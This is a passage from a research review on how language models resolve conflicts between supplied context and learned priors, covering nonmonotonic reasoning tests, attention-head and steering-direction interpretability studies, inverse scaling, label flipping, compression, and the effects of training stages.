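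One researcher sorted findings into obvious, ambiguous and counter-intuitive ones, then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 about each finding in five ways, ten times over. On questions about whether something rose, fell or stayed about the same, telling the models to think step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points for obvious findings and by 13.8 points, from 70% to 83.8%, for counter-intuitive ones. He concludes that written reasoning only partly overcomes a model's first intuition.

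Without the instruction, accuracy on the obvious findings was also around 70%, judging by the other averages, though the paper does not print the figure. This rules out the explanation that the counter-intuitive findings had less room to improve. It also means that models did no worse on surprising findings without the instruction, although one would expect them to if their intuitions were pulling them towards the wrong answer. Across all five prompts, accuracy was 68.2% on the obvious findings and 69% on the counter-intuitive ones.

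The comparison also rests on only 13 obvious and 8 counter-intuitive cases. Each counter-intuitive case can move its group's average by up to 12.5 points, so one or two cases that barely improved could account for the whole difference in the gains. The difference is highly significant in the paper's statistical test, but the test lets cases differ only in overall difficulty, not in how much they benefit from step-by-step reasoning. Three people who also classified the findings agreed only moderately on which were surprising (0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

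Averages also hide large differences between the models. Across all the prompts, GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of the answers right on the eight counter-intuitive cases, and GPT-4.1 got 43.2%.

### Rules with exceptions

A sound reasoner who learns that penguins don't fly still accepts the rule "birds fly", but the models in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* often dropped it. The researchers asked seven open models from around 2023 whether birds fly. If a model said yes, they told it that penguins don't fly and asked again. With abstract rules such as "birds have property P", four of the seven never accepted the rule again after being told of an exception. The paper's abstract describes the models' response to exceptions as resembling human reasoning, but the paper also says that people go on accepting the rule.

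The models' agreement with rules such as "birds fly" also fell when the added sentence supported the rule ("Owls fly") or had nothing to do with it. After a supporting example, Mixtral accepted fewer than 10% of the abstract rules. Reading "birds fly" as a claim about every bird can't explain this drop, because flying owls are no reason to reject the rule on any reading. Perhaps being asked the same question twice led the models to suspect that their first answer was wrong.

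By 2025, results were better, at least for the strongest models. Kirkpatrick and Sterken used models mostly from 2023 and 2024, and on 15 uncontroversial patterns of default reasoning Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96%. Replacing familiar words with invented ones, such as "zarpies" for a kind of animal, changed the pattern of answers very little, so the models were not just recalling facts about birds. The averages over all 28 models show where the others had trouble:

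| What the model reads | Question | Right answer | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Can we reasonably infer that Tweety flies? | Yes | 80.5 |
| The same, but Tweety does not fly. | Can we reasonably infer that Tweety flies? | No | 87.0 |
| Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A is not on the table. | Can we reasonably infer that B is on the table? | Yes | 59.2 |
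| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Does it follow deductively that Tweety flies? | No | 25.1 |

Models handled an exception well when the question was about the exceptional individual, but did little better than guessing when it was about another one. One misplaced block is no reason to doubt where the next one is, just as the story about John doesn't change his dinner guests' taste in soup. Doubting the next block is another way of applying an unusual premise too broadly.

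The last row shows the reverse mistake. Most models answered that it follows with certainty that Tweety flies, which would be true only if "birds fly" covered every bird. Kirkpatrick and Sterken allow that a habit of answering "yes" could produce part of this result, but some of the written reasoning supports their other explanation. In wrong answers from three models that had reasoned step by step, they found cases where the model explicitly treated an exception as a counterexample to the rule. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of a 2023 version of GPT-4 by 12.6 points and Llama 2 70B by 41.5 points, but it raised the score of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o by 17.4 points.

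Some newer models still have difficulty with rules that have exceptions, even when common sense is not involved. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models on 900 generated conversations about invented things with invented properties, so that they cannot know the answers in advance. Each conversation begins with some rules and then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model has to say whether a conclusion holds, fails or is undecided. GPT-5.1, without reasoning mode, was right 64.3% of the time in the easier conversations about rules with exceptions and 55.1% in the harder ones. It did better when narrower categories inherited properties from broader ones, with at least 93% on the easier versions and 70.5% on the harder ones.

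Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate when a new fact supported a conclusion they had already accepted than when it defeated one. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A model that just repeated its previous answer would show the same gap, because only a defeating fact changes the right answer. However, several models correctly identified the new fact as weakening the conclusion, then affirmed the conclusion anyway.

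## How the conflict is settled inside the network

When a model correctly notes a new fact and then answers against it, the answer doesn't show at what point the fact lost its influence. With open models, researchers can follow two candidate answers through the network's calculations and change those calculations to see which ones affect the final answer. They have mostly studied a very simple conflict, in which a false statement about a fact comes just before a question about it.

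### From text to scores

The models consist of a stack of *layers*, 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 32 in Pythia 6.9B. For each token in the text, the network holds a list of numbers, and each layer adds to it:

list after a layer = list before it + output of the attention block + output of the feed-forward block

The *attention block* brings in information from earlier tokens. It contains several *attention heads*. Each head assigns weights to the earlier tokens and adds information mostly from those with the largest weights. Some heads copy, which means that they raise the score of a word that has already appeared. The *feed-forward block* works on one token at a time, and earlier research found that these blocks contribute many stored associations, such as the one between "iPhone" and "Apple". After the last layer, the network turns the list at the final token into a score for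 every token in its vocabulary. The scores determine the probabilities, and for any two answers:

odds of A against B = e^(score of A − score of B)

A head that adds one point more to A's score than to B's multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2.7. This is approximate, because the network rescales the list before it computes the scores. A prior and a context both add to the scores, so both can influence an answer without any part of the network comparing them.

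### One prompt, layer by layer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, traced how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, processes prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with Apple, the answer it learned in training, or Google, the answer stated in the prompt. It favored the stated answer in 96% of 10,000 such prompts.

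To see how it won, they used a method known as the *logit lens*. It applies the network's final conversion to the list at an earlier layer, which gives the scores the words would have if the network stopped there. On average, the two answers developed as follows:

1. In the first layers, the remembered answer scored highest at the subject ("iPhone") and the stated answer at its own position ("Google"). The first feed-forward block raised the remembered answer's score at the second "iPhone" from 0.9 to 1.93.
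2. At the final token, where the network predicts the next word, both answers started with scores below 1 and rose through the layers to around 15.
3. After the fifth layer, the stated answer pulled ahead. Attention blocks contributed more to its lead than feed-forward blocks did, and a few heads did most of the work. In layer 9, for example, two heads supplied 65% of the block's contribution to the lead.
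4. In the last layers, two other heads reduced the lead. They too gave most of their weight to the word "Google", but they lowered its score.

The two late heads accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total effect against the stated answer. They helped the remembered answer, "Apple", only by lowering the stated answer's score. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weight these heads gave to the stated word by five, the share of remembered answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia 6.9B raised the share from 30% to 50%.

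Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work and found the same late heads in both models, but they also found problems with the prompts. The 10,000 prompts were supposed to cover only facts that the model recalled correctly, yet GPT-2 small's top prediction was right for only 5,179 of them when the false statement was removed. More than half of the prompts were about cars or computing, and most of those named products that begin with the maker's name, such as "Honda Aviator". A high score for "Honda" at the product name may therefore reflect the word itself rather than a stored fact. With prompts about entertainment or law, the early signal at the subject was missing, and the answer stated in the prompt usually still scored higher after the two heads were boosted.

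Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as changing the heads. When the second sentence became a question ("What company developed iPhone?"), GPT-2 small gave the remembered answer 49.8% of the time, compared with 5% for the repeated sentence. Much of the stated answer's original success therefore came from the model's tendency to complete a repeated sentence the same way. Dotsinski and colleagues then boosted the two heads as well and reported 94% remembered answers, but this excludes the 1,403 of 4,329 prompts on which the model now gave neither answer. Including those prompts, the share is 64%. Many such answers would be expected if the heads lower the probability of the stated word without raising that of the remembered one.

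In Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, the method hardly worked. The researchers found only one head that strongly favoured the stated answer. Neither switching it off nor boosting the two heads that most favoured the remembered answer had much effect, and the share of remembered answers rose only from 15% to 22%. The process may be spread over more heads in larger models, or the logit lens may miss part of it. The timing does seem to be general. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 31 models and found that the two answers clearly separated only in the second half of the layers.

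### Memory heads and context heads

The idea that some heads promote the memorised answer and others the answer given in the context comes from a slightly earlier paper, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The researchers told Pythia 1.4B that the capital of Poland is London and then asked it for the capital. They calculated how much each of the model's 384 heads added to the score of "London" compared with "Warsaw". They called heads that added more to "Warsaw" *memory heads* and heads that added more to "London" *in-context heads*.

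In a test on nearly 63,000 combinations of countries and false capitals, multiplying the output of one memory head by −0.7 raised the share of stated answers from 26% to 86.2% and reduced the share of remembered answers from 43% to 4%. A multiplier of zero would switch the head off, but a negative multiplier makes it push against the answer it used to support. The result therefore shows that this head can change the model's answer, but not that it normally decides it.

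Pushing the model toward remembered answers was harder, as amplifying the memory head raised their share only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues also found that many of the words the head promotes relate to geography. On a set of facts from other domains, amplifying the head made both the remembered and the stated answers less common. The head therefore seems to supply place names rather than represent memory in general.

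*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) extended the approach to eight models and to groups of heads. Its method, path patching, replaces a head's output with its output from another prompt and measures the effect along chosen routes through the network. The researchers then removed the heads that favoured the unwanted source. They picked these heads using capitals alone and tested the result on official languages, countries and continents as well, so all the tests were still about geography.

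### One head in two roles

If an attention head only recalls what the model has memorized, switching it off should raise the probability of the answer stated in the context, however the context is written. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this on Gemma 2B in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, using either a single false sentence about a capital or a coherent passage arguing for the false answer. They took the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the stated answer after the single sentence, then removed the same heads after the passage. The table shows the change in that probability in percentage points.

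| Head switched off | After a single sentence | After a coherent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

The last two heads favored the remembered answer after the sentence and the stated answer after the passage. The researchers chose the heads for their large effects in the first test, so smaller effects in the second would be expected, but that can't explain why two of them changed direction. Li and colleagues conclude that a single head can carry information from both sources, and that its role depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

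This also makes it hard to change several heads at once. After a coherent passage, the probability of the remembered answer was 0.03. Switching off the most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

A small theoretical network shows how this can happen. It has two layers with one head each, and it has to do two tasks: recall a fact about a subject, and repeat the word that followed an earlier appearance of some token. The head in the second layer serves both. When a prompt calls for both tasks at once, the network gives the remembered fact if

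e^(C₂) × C₄ > e^(C₁) × C₃

and otherwise repeats the word from the text. C₁ and C₂ set how much weight the head gives to the word to be copied and to the subject of the fact, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then raises each answer. Suppose the copied word is winning. Each head, tested alone, looks like a context head. But once the first is gone, the second no longer receives the signal to copy and recalls the fact instead. Removing both therefore destroys the remembered answer that the intervention was meant to restore.

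The researchers' method, JuICE (for "Just Run Twice"), avoids this by running the model twice. They first use only four example prompts to look for heads whose scaling helps the wanted answer in every kind of context. The unchanged model then processes the prompt once, and the program saves those heads' outputs. In the second run, the program adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, with a negative sign for heads that need weakening. In the small network, this subtracts what the second head contributed while it was copying but leaves what it contributes once it starts to recall the fact.

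The next table shows the percentage of cases in which three models gave the true answer after a coherent passage arguing for a false one, averaged over six kinds of fact. "Removing heads" is the method from *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, and "one run" is the new method without the first run.

| | No change | Told to use memory | Removing heads | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
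| Gemma 2B | 0.2 | 10.5 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2 | 19.8 | 54.5 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.4 | 3.7 | 39.2 | 73.7 | 84.7 |

The unaltered models scored between 78.1% and 82.5% when given no false statement. The two-run method therefore restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the false passage, even though the models had almost never given the true answer before it was applied. A false passage evidently leaves the stored fact in place. The method also worked on facts about athletes, authors and companies, though the researchers had chosen the heads using only capitals.

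Part of the gain comes from better recall of facts rather than from resisting the passage. Li and colleagues report that with the two-run method, Llama 3 8B scored 84.5% even when there was no false statement, almost six points above its usual score. Most of that improvement came from questions about book authors, where accuracy rose from 55.6% to 86.5%.

In the other direction, the method raised the average share of answers that agreed with the context from 35–45% to about 66% on five test sets.

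### A direction for choosing the source

The researchers who studied heads looked for parts of the network that favour one answer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked instead for a part that represents which source to use. They gave the model a context stating that the capital of France is London, told it either to ignore the context or to use only the context, and then asked for the capital. A model got credit only if it answered correctly under both instructions, much like the consistency measure for the paired soup stories. They first trained the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples of this task.

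They then used *activation patching*, which replaces some activations from one run with those from another. The two prompts differed only in the instruction. If copying certain activations from the "ignore" run into the "listen" run changes the answer from London to Paris, those activations must carry the effect of the instruction. Copying the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 at the final token was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The answer became readable only in later layers, with layer 24 contributing heavily for both sources. This order suggests that the network selects a source before it retrieves the answer.

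Next, they searched for a single direction in the activations after layer 16. They left the model's weights fixed and adjusted the direction until swapping only the part of the activations along it was as effective as possible at switching the answer. With the direction in hand, they could remove the written instruction and set the value themselves:

new activations = old activations − their part along the direction + c × the direction

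With c = 6 the model should answer London, and with c = −6 it should answer Paris. The model gave both intended answers in 83% of cases, compared with 95% for written instructions. The drop is modest given that the intervention changes one value in one layer.

The same direction also worked in versions of the model without the special training. With it, the ordinary instruction-following model gave both right answers 73% of the time, far more often than with written instructions. The base model, when given ten worked examples, also did better with the direction than with instructions, but without examples it never gave both right answers. The direction also worked on other sets of questions. Minder and colleagues found directions with a similar effect in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, though they had to search for a new one in each model family. They leave open whether changing the value also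 affects other behaviour, such as following instructions.

An intervention that switches the answer does not prove that the unaltered model chooses this way, because the search favored any direction that could change the output, including one the model seldom uses. Minder and colleagues have some evidence against this worry. Versions of the model in which the two written instructions produced more widely separated values along the direction also did better at the task (a correlation of 0.908).

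*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies a different influence, the stated authority of a claim. The researchers estimate directions for authority from prompts in which context and memory agree, so a difference in the answer can't be mistaken for a difference in authority. They then swap the values along these directions between high-authority and low-authority prompts in which context and memory conflict. If the unaltered model relies on such a direction, giving a low-authority claim the value of a high-authority one should make the model follow that claim more often.

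Minder and colleagues also found that both training and the direction generally worked better when the model could copy the answer from the context. In their arithmetic questions, a context might state outright that (5 + 1) ÷ 2 is 7. It might instead state only that 5 + 1 is 8, so the model has to work out that the answer is 4. This limit matters for John's soup because that story also requires the model to work out the answer.

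### Conflicts in code

In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts in outputs longer than the one or two words needed to name a capital. They asked three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, to write short Python programs, and recorded each model's usual solution. Then they repeated the task with a statement that a function or operator in that solution was deprecated (should no longer be used) or had been replaced by another function. If the model used the old function anyway, they counted the program as based on parametric knowledge.

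All three models mostly kept using their usual functions. They followed the statement least often when it concerned an operator, which Bae and colleagues find unsurprising because operators are very unlikely to be removed from Python. When the statement included a replacement, the largest model was much more likely than the others to mix the two sources, using both the old function and the new one in the same program. Code that followed the context was less often correct when the statement included a replacement than when it only described the old function as deprecated.

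To see whether the activations contain information about the conflict, the researchers trained probes on those at the first token of each answer. Within a single domain, the probes became more accurate in later layers. When the researchers trained them on questions about capitals and Olympic winners and tested them on code, accuracy was mostly close to chance (50%). It reached 80.65% in the largest model, where layers 18 to 21 gave the strongest results. Because that is the highest of many scores from different layers and models, it probably overstates how well such a probe would do on new data.

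The probe's task was to distinguish answers based on the context from answers based on memory, and both kinds came from prompts with a conflict. Bae and colleagues describe this as detecting knowledge conflicts, but the probe predicts which source the model will use, not whether the two sources disagree. Detecting conflict would require comparing these prompts with matched prompts in which the statement agrees with the model's memory.

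The researchers also steered the models by changing their activations. At best, this was 12.6% more successful than a random baseline, a small effect compared with the results for capitals. The effect depended on the model's size, the task and the direction of the change.

### From capitals to everyday expectations

These experiments mostly use facts such as capitals, manufacturers and authors. The example closest to an everyday expectation is in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, where something is purple in the context but the model's memory supports green. Even there, the answer given by the context is a word that appears in it. Studies described earlier looked inside networks for signs that an event is impossible or that a character has acted out of character, but did not trace how a prior and a context compete to determine an answer.

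The explanation of the iPhone prompt doesn't directly apply to the soup story. GPT-2 could use a stored link between "iPhone" and "Apple", but no model has anything stored about this John. A model's expectation about him must come from what it learned about people and soup, and it isn't known where in the network that expectation adds to the score of "no". A copying head can raise the score of "Google", but it can't supply the "yes" in the soup story, so some other part of the network has to derive it.

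The paired stories would suit activation patching, because the hot-soup and cold-soup versions differ by one word. Researchers could copy activations from one version to the other, layer by layer and token by token, to find where the stated taste begins to determine the answer. They would need to include pairs in which breaking the assumption makes the right answer "no", such as the one about Kevin's school reunion. Otherwise they might find only a part of the network that favours "yes".

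A similar check would apply to the direction Minder and colleagues found. If it represents reliance on context in general, setting it towards the context should make a model more accurate on stories that break an assumption, whichever answer is right, without making it less accurate on stories that follow one. It should also not change the expectation about John's dinner guests.

Even that test could fail for a reason unrelated to choosing between sources. The model may not infer that the soup has gone cold, and shifting it towards the context would not supply that inference. Researchers would therefore need to trace the conflict only in stories where the model correctly answers separate questions about John's taste and the soup's temperature.

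## Effects of model size and training

A larger model could do better or worse than a smaller one on the story about John's soup. It has usually learned more firmly what is normal, which raises the prior odds of the usual answer. It also usually uses context better, which makes the story stronger evidence. Under the odds formula, the answer changes when the strength of the evidence exceeds the prior odds, so the effect of size depends on which grows faster.

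Suppose a small model's prior odds favour "no" by 3 to 1, and the story shifts them towards "yes" by a factor of only 2. The model wrongly answers "no". A larger model might start at 9 to 1 for "no", but the story shifts its odds by a factor of 30, so it answers "yes". If the larger model starts at 100 to 1, however, a factor of 30 is too small, and it also wrongly answers "no".

On balance, larger versions of Flan-T5 did better on the paired stories. They were more accurate when a story broke an assumption, although the accuracy gap between the paired stories grew from 12 points in the smallest version to 21, 19 and 19 points in the larger ones.

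### Famous quotations and redefined symbols

The best-known evidence that larger models can do worse comes from a public contest to find tasks where this happens. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks out of 99 submissions and attributes the worse performance on four of them to strong priors.

One of these tasks asks for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". The model gets credit if it assigns "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". Another task redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, which is now 4. Human checkers agreed with the official answer on every example they saw from both tasks.

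Most model families did steadily worse on the quotations as they grew. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. The results for redefined symbols were noisier, but in every family the largest model did worse than the smallest.

The small models may not be reading the instruction any better. A small model that has not memorized the quotation may assign a higher probability to "heavy" than to "fonder" just because "heavy" appears in the prompt. The contest rewarded people for finding tasks with this trend, so its results can't show how common the trend is. The organisers did check that the trend held in unreleased models that the contestants could not have tested.

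Larger models soon reversed some of these trends. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters and found that performance still got worse with size on only four of the 11 tasks. They suggest that small models can't do either the real task or an easier one that resembles it, medium-sized models do the easier one by mistake, and only very large models do the real one. But PaLM recovered only slightly on the quotations, and its largest version still did worse than its smallest on redefined symbols.

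Model size did not consistently predict performance on the altered riddles, a more recent test of the same kind. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than both.

### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found the opposite effect of size. Each prompt contained 16 examples of each label, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, followed by a new item to label. The researchers then swapped the labels, so that every favourable review was marked negative. They still scored answers by the true labels, so a model that learned the swap would score close to zero.

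Accuracy for text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell from 90.3% when the examples in the prompt had correct labels to 22.5% when the labels were swapped, so it usually followed the examples. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary labels. The paper concludes that the ability to override a prior emerges with model size.

The comparison between OpenAI's models is weak evidence for an effect of model size. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, but its performance only fell to the level of guessing, and the paper counts it as a "small" model because it behaved like one. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002. The results for PaLM are more convincing because its three versions differed only in size.

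*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models still can't learn swapped labels. On two sets of film reviews, 51.6% and 52.6% of the models' answers matched the swapped label, about the same as guessing. The paper also stresses that the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero, but this figure is meaningless because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which are always opposites.

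The two kinds of test probably give conflicting results because they require different abilities. A model can follow the instruction about "heavy" by repeating a word, so reading better helps it little, while remembering the quotation better makes it worse at the task. Learning a swap requires inferring a rule from 32 examples, which small models do badly. The soup story also requires inference, so larger models would probably do better on it, as larger Flan-T5 models did.

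### Facts squeezed into a few vectors

Processing long documents takes a lot of computation, so some systems first convert them into a shorter form that only a model can read. *When Less is More* (2026) tests what happens to contradicted facts during this conversion. A *compressor*, itself a language model, turns 256 tokens into a few vectors (lists of numbers), for example 16 vectors at 16-fold compression. A second model, the *decoder*, must reproduce the original text from the vectors alone.

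The researchers trained compressors of nine sizes from two model families on web text. They trained them to produce vectors from which the decoder could rebuild a passage and predict the next one. In the main experiments, the decoder was always the same Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and its weights did not change.

They then compressed 1,954 passages that contradict a known fact, such as one stating that Einstein was born in France. Each passage had a question whose answer options were the one stated in the passage and plausible real-world ones. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the stated answer was chosen, averaged over the two collections that supplied the passages. The last column gives BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences a rebuilt text shares with the original.

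| Compressor | 4-fold | 16-fold | 64-fold | BLEU at 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 83 | 78 | 53 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 3B | 83 | 82 | 62 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA 11B | 73 | 70 | 57 | 0.85 |
| LLaMA 90B | 71 | 65 | 53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83 | 82 | 52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83 | 82 | 56 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B | 84 | 83 | 62 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83 | 81 | 61 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 32B | 74 | 67 | 52 | 0.85 |

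At 16-fold compression, the largest LLaMA compressor kept the stated fact in 65% of cases, compared with 82% for the 3-billion-parameter version, although the largest had the highest BLEU score in the family. BLEU can easily miss such errors because replacing "France" with "Germany" changes only one word in a passage. The BLEU scores also come from ordinary web text, so they don't measure how well the compressors preserved the altered passages. At 64-fold compression, the compressors with 3 or 4 billion parameters did best, and the smallest did as badly as the largest.

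The paper explains the decline mainly as "knowledge overwriting", in which a large compressor replaces information in the passage with what it learned in training. But the large compressors also lost details that contradicted nothing. On questions such as who did what to whom, accuracy at 16-fold compression was 83% for the two smaller LLaMA compressors, 67% for the 11B and 60% for the 90B, a steeper fall than for contradicted facts. The large compressors may therefore preserve less detail in general, with the usual answer filling the gaps. Tests on passages about invented people would help to separate these explanations, because no model has a stored answer about them.

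Size may not be the only cause of the decline. In the LLaMA family, the decline begins with the switch to the 11B and 90B models, which were built for images as well as text. The researchers removed the part that handles images. In the Qwen3 family, the results for contradicted facts at 4-fold and 16-fold compression hardly changed up to 8 billion parameters, so the evidence for a decline there comes only from the 32B model. The researchers also discarded every question that all five Qwen3 compressors answered correctly at 16-fold compression, which exaggerates the differences between those compressors but can't change their order.

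A weak decoder does not seem to be the main problem. The 32B Qwen3 compressor with a 32B decoder kept the stated fact in 63% and 74% of cases on the two collections, compared with 66% and 81% for a 4B compressor with a 4B decoder.

The researchers also found that larger compressors spread information over more independent directions in the vectors, and they suggest that this leaves room for plausible alternatives to the stated fact. When they trimmed the weakest directions from the 8B Qwen3 compressor's vectors, its score on one collection rose from 89.3% to 91%, but heavier trimming lowered it to 78%. They don't present this as a complete explanation.

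These findings are about text compressed into a few vectors, so they may not hold for text that a model reads directly. A model given the whole passage can still use the word "France" when it answers, while the decoder has only the information the compressor kept.

### How training text sets the balance

Models of the same size can rely on their context to different degrees because they were trained on different text. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, changing one property of the text at a time.

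1. When each document described a person only once, the network learned to recall facts but not to read them from a passage. In a conflict it always gave the remembered fact.
2. When each document described every person twice in different words, the network could use the first description to predict the second. It learned both to read and to recall, but in a conflict it followed the passage, however well it knew the fact.
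3. When the researchers also changed 1% of the facts in the earlier descriptions, the network came to prefer its memory, which had become more reliable than the passages. But it also became worse at reading. By the end, it correctly answered only 31.5% of questions about new people from a passage.
4. When some people also appeared far more often than others, that figure rose to 84%. The network now gave remembered facts about the most common people and followed the passage for the rarest.

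The last network behaved most like a sensible reader, and it needed repetition, a few errors and uneven coverage in its training text to do so. When coverage was uneven but the text had no errors, the network still followed the passage almost regardless of how well it had learned the fact. Kim and colleagues warn that developers could upset this balance if they remove too much repetition from training text or make its coverage too even. Jeripity Venkata cites the work as consistent with the finding that models that had already answered were harder to sway about famous subjects than about obscure ones.

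The same order of events appeared in Pythia, a family of real language models whose developers published copies saved during training. The models learned to read facts from a passage before they learned to recall them from memory. When the passage and memory conflicted, the models followed the passage at first but later shifted towards memory. Larger models shifted further, and by the end of training the largest almost always gave the remembered fact. This is the clearest evidence here that size strengthens priors, but the models were trained only to predict text and had at most 6.9 billion parameters.

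The implications of these results for the soup story are less clear. John resembles the rare people in the experiment, because the model has nothing stored about him and has to rely on the text. But "people like soup hot" resembles a fact about a common person, because it appears many times in the training data. The invented biographies contained no general rules, so they can't show which influence would be stronger.

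### Instruction tuning

After learning to predict text, most models go through *instruction tuning*, further training on examples of requests and good responses. Kim and colleagues found that this made models follow the context more, as one would expect, since many requests come with a document to use. Instruction tuning raised the share of conflicts in which Pythia 6.9B gave the stated fact from 5% to 78%. For Olmo 7B, another open model, the share rose from 39% to 72%.

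Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models repeatedly during instruction tuning and found that reliance on context first rose and then fell, a pattern that a comparison of models before and after tuning can miss. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy on questions about passages that contradict known facts rose from about 30% to 60%, then dropped to around 35%. On one set about fictional world events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The model's scores on standard tests kept improving after the decline began. The pattern appeared in three model families and with three sets of training examples. It also appeared when the task was to end a famous quotation differently.

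Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **The model learns new facts that compete with the passages.** They removed training examples that mentioned countries or capitals, then tested the model on capitals. Reliance on context still fell.
- **Too few examples include a passage.** They kept only the examples that came with one, about 30% of the set. Reliance still fell.
- **In some examples the passage isn't needed.** They removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the passage. Reliance then hardly fell.

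The model can answer some training questions from either the passage or memory, such as which country Lionel Messi plays for when the passage is an overview of his career. Goyal and colleagues argue that such examples do little harm early in training, when the model makes its largest errors on questions that it can answer only from the passage. Reducing these errors teaches it to use the passage. Once it has learned to, most of the remaining error comes from questions like the one about Messi, and the model can reduce it further by relying on memory.

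They proved that this happens in a simplified network with one layer. In Llama 2 7B, attention to the passage also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that this changed its answers. The filtering experiments are better evidence for the explanation. A smaller training set can't account for the last result, because keeping only 30% of the examples had not stopped the decline.

This is compatible with the gains Kim and colleagues measured, because a model can end up relying on context more than it did before instruction tuning but less than at its peak. The two papers also used different conflicts, which may explain why the lasting gain was much smaller for Llama 2 7B.

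Other tests suggest that instruction tuning can strengthen priors. When labels were swapped, PaLM's accuracy, measured against the original labels, fell as low as 31%, which showed that it was learning the swap. Its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, learned the swap less well, and its accuracy never fell clearly below guessing. McKenzie and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were especially prone to correct mistakes in a sentence they were supposed to repeat exactly. However, text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned, and it followed swapped labels well.

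The content of the training examples may explain much of this variation. Flan-PaLM's examples used labels with their ordinary meanings, so the model could do well by relying on those meanings. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training in which arbitrary symbols replace the labels. This training restored the ability to follow swapped labels, although none of its examples contained swapped labels.

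Instruction-tuning data may also contain too few examples that depend on supplied text. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction tuning can make models worse at using information from a user's message. This happened when the prompt used the chat format, which marks who is speaking. Few examples in the three training sets they examined depended on information in the user's message, and they suggest that models therefore learn to give users' words less weight.

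*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2026) reports that adding passages to the training examples makes models rely more on the text they are given. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) found that Qwen3 models trained with more context did better when a passage supported the right answer, but generally worse when there was no passage or when the passage contradicted the right answer. The pattern was similar in models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

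### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers often train models further after instruction tuning. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In *reinforcement learning*, it produces its own responses and receives rewards for good ones, such as answers that a program verifies as correct.

*Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) tracks how features of a passage, such as the number of words it shares with the question, affect whether a model uses it. Instruction tuning made all the models sensitive to the same features. DPO then removed much of this sensitivity in some models, but in Llama 3.1 8B it increased the effect of shared words. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model did not show the same increase, but this may not be an effect of size, because the two models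 had different preference data. The paper attributes the result to differences between the preferred and rejected responses. Reinforcement learning mostly kept the direction of DPO's changes.

*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compares training the same starting model on example answers, with DPO, and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Before training, the researchers looked for a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it follows the context, as Minder and colleagues had done. Pushing the starting model's activations along this direction made it follow the context more. Pushing against the direction after training suppressed the gains from example answers and DPO. These gains therefore seem to come largely from making more use of something the model already had.

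Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Jang and colleagues tested four models with reasoning mode on and off, and three did worse at simplified puzzles with it on. The models had already been trained, so this comparison can't show how the training affected their answers without reasoning.

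## Methods that make models follow the context, and the errors they add

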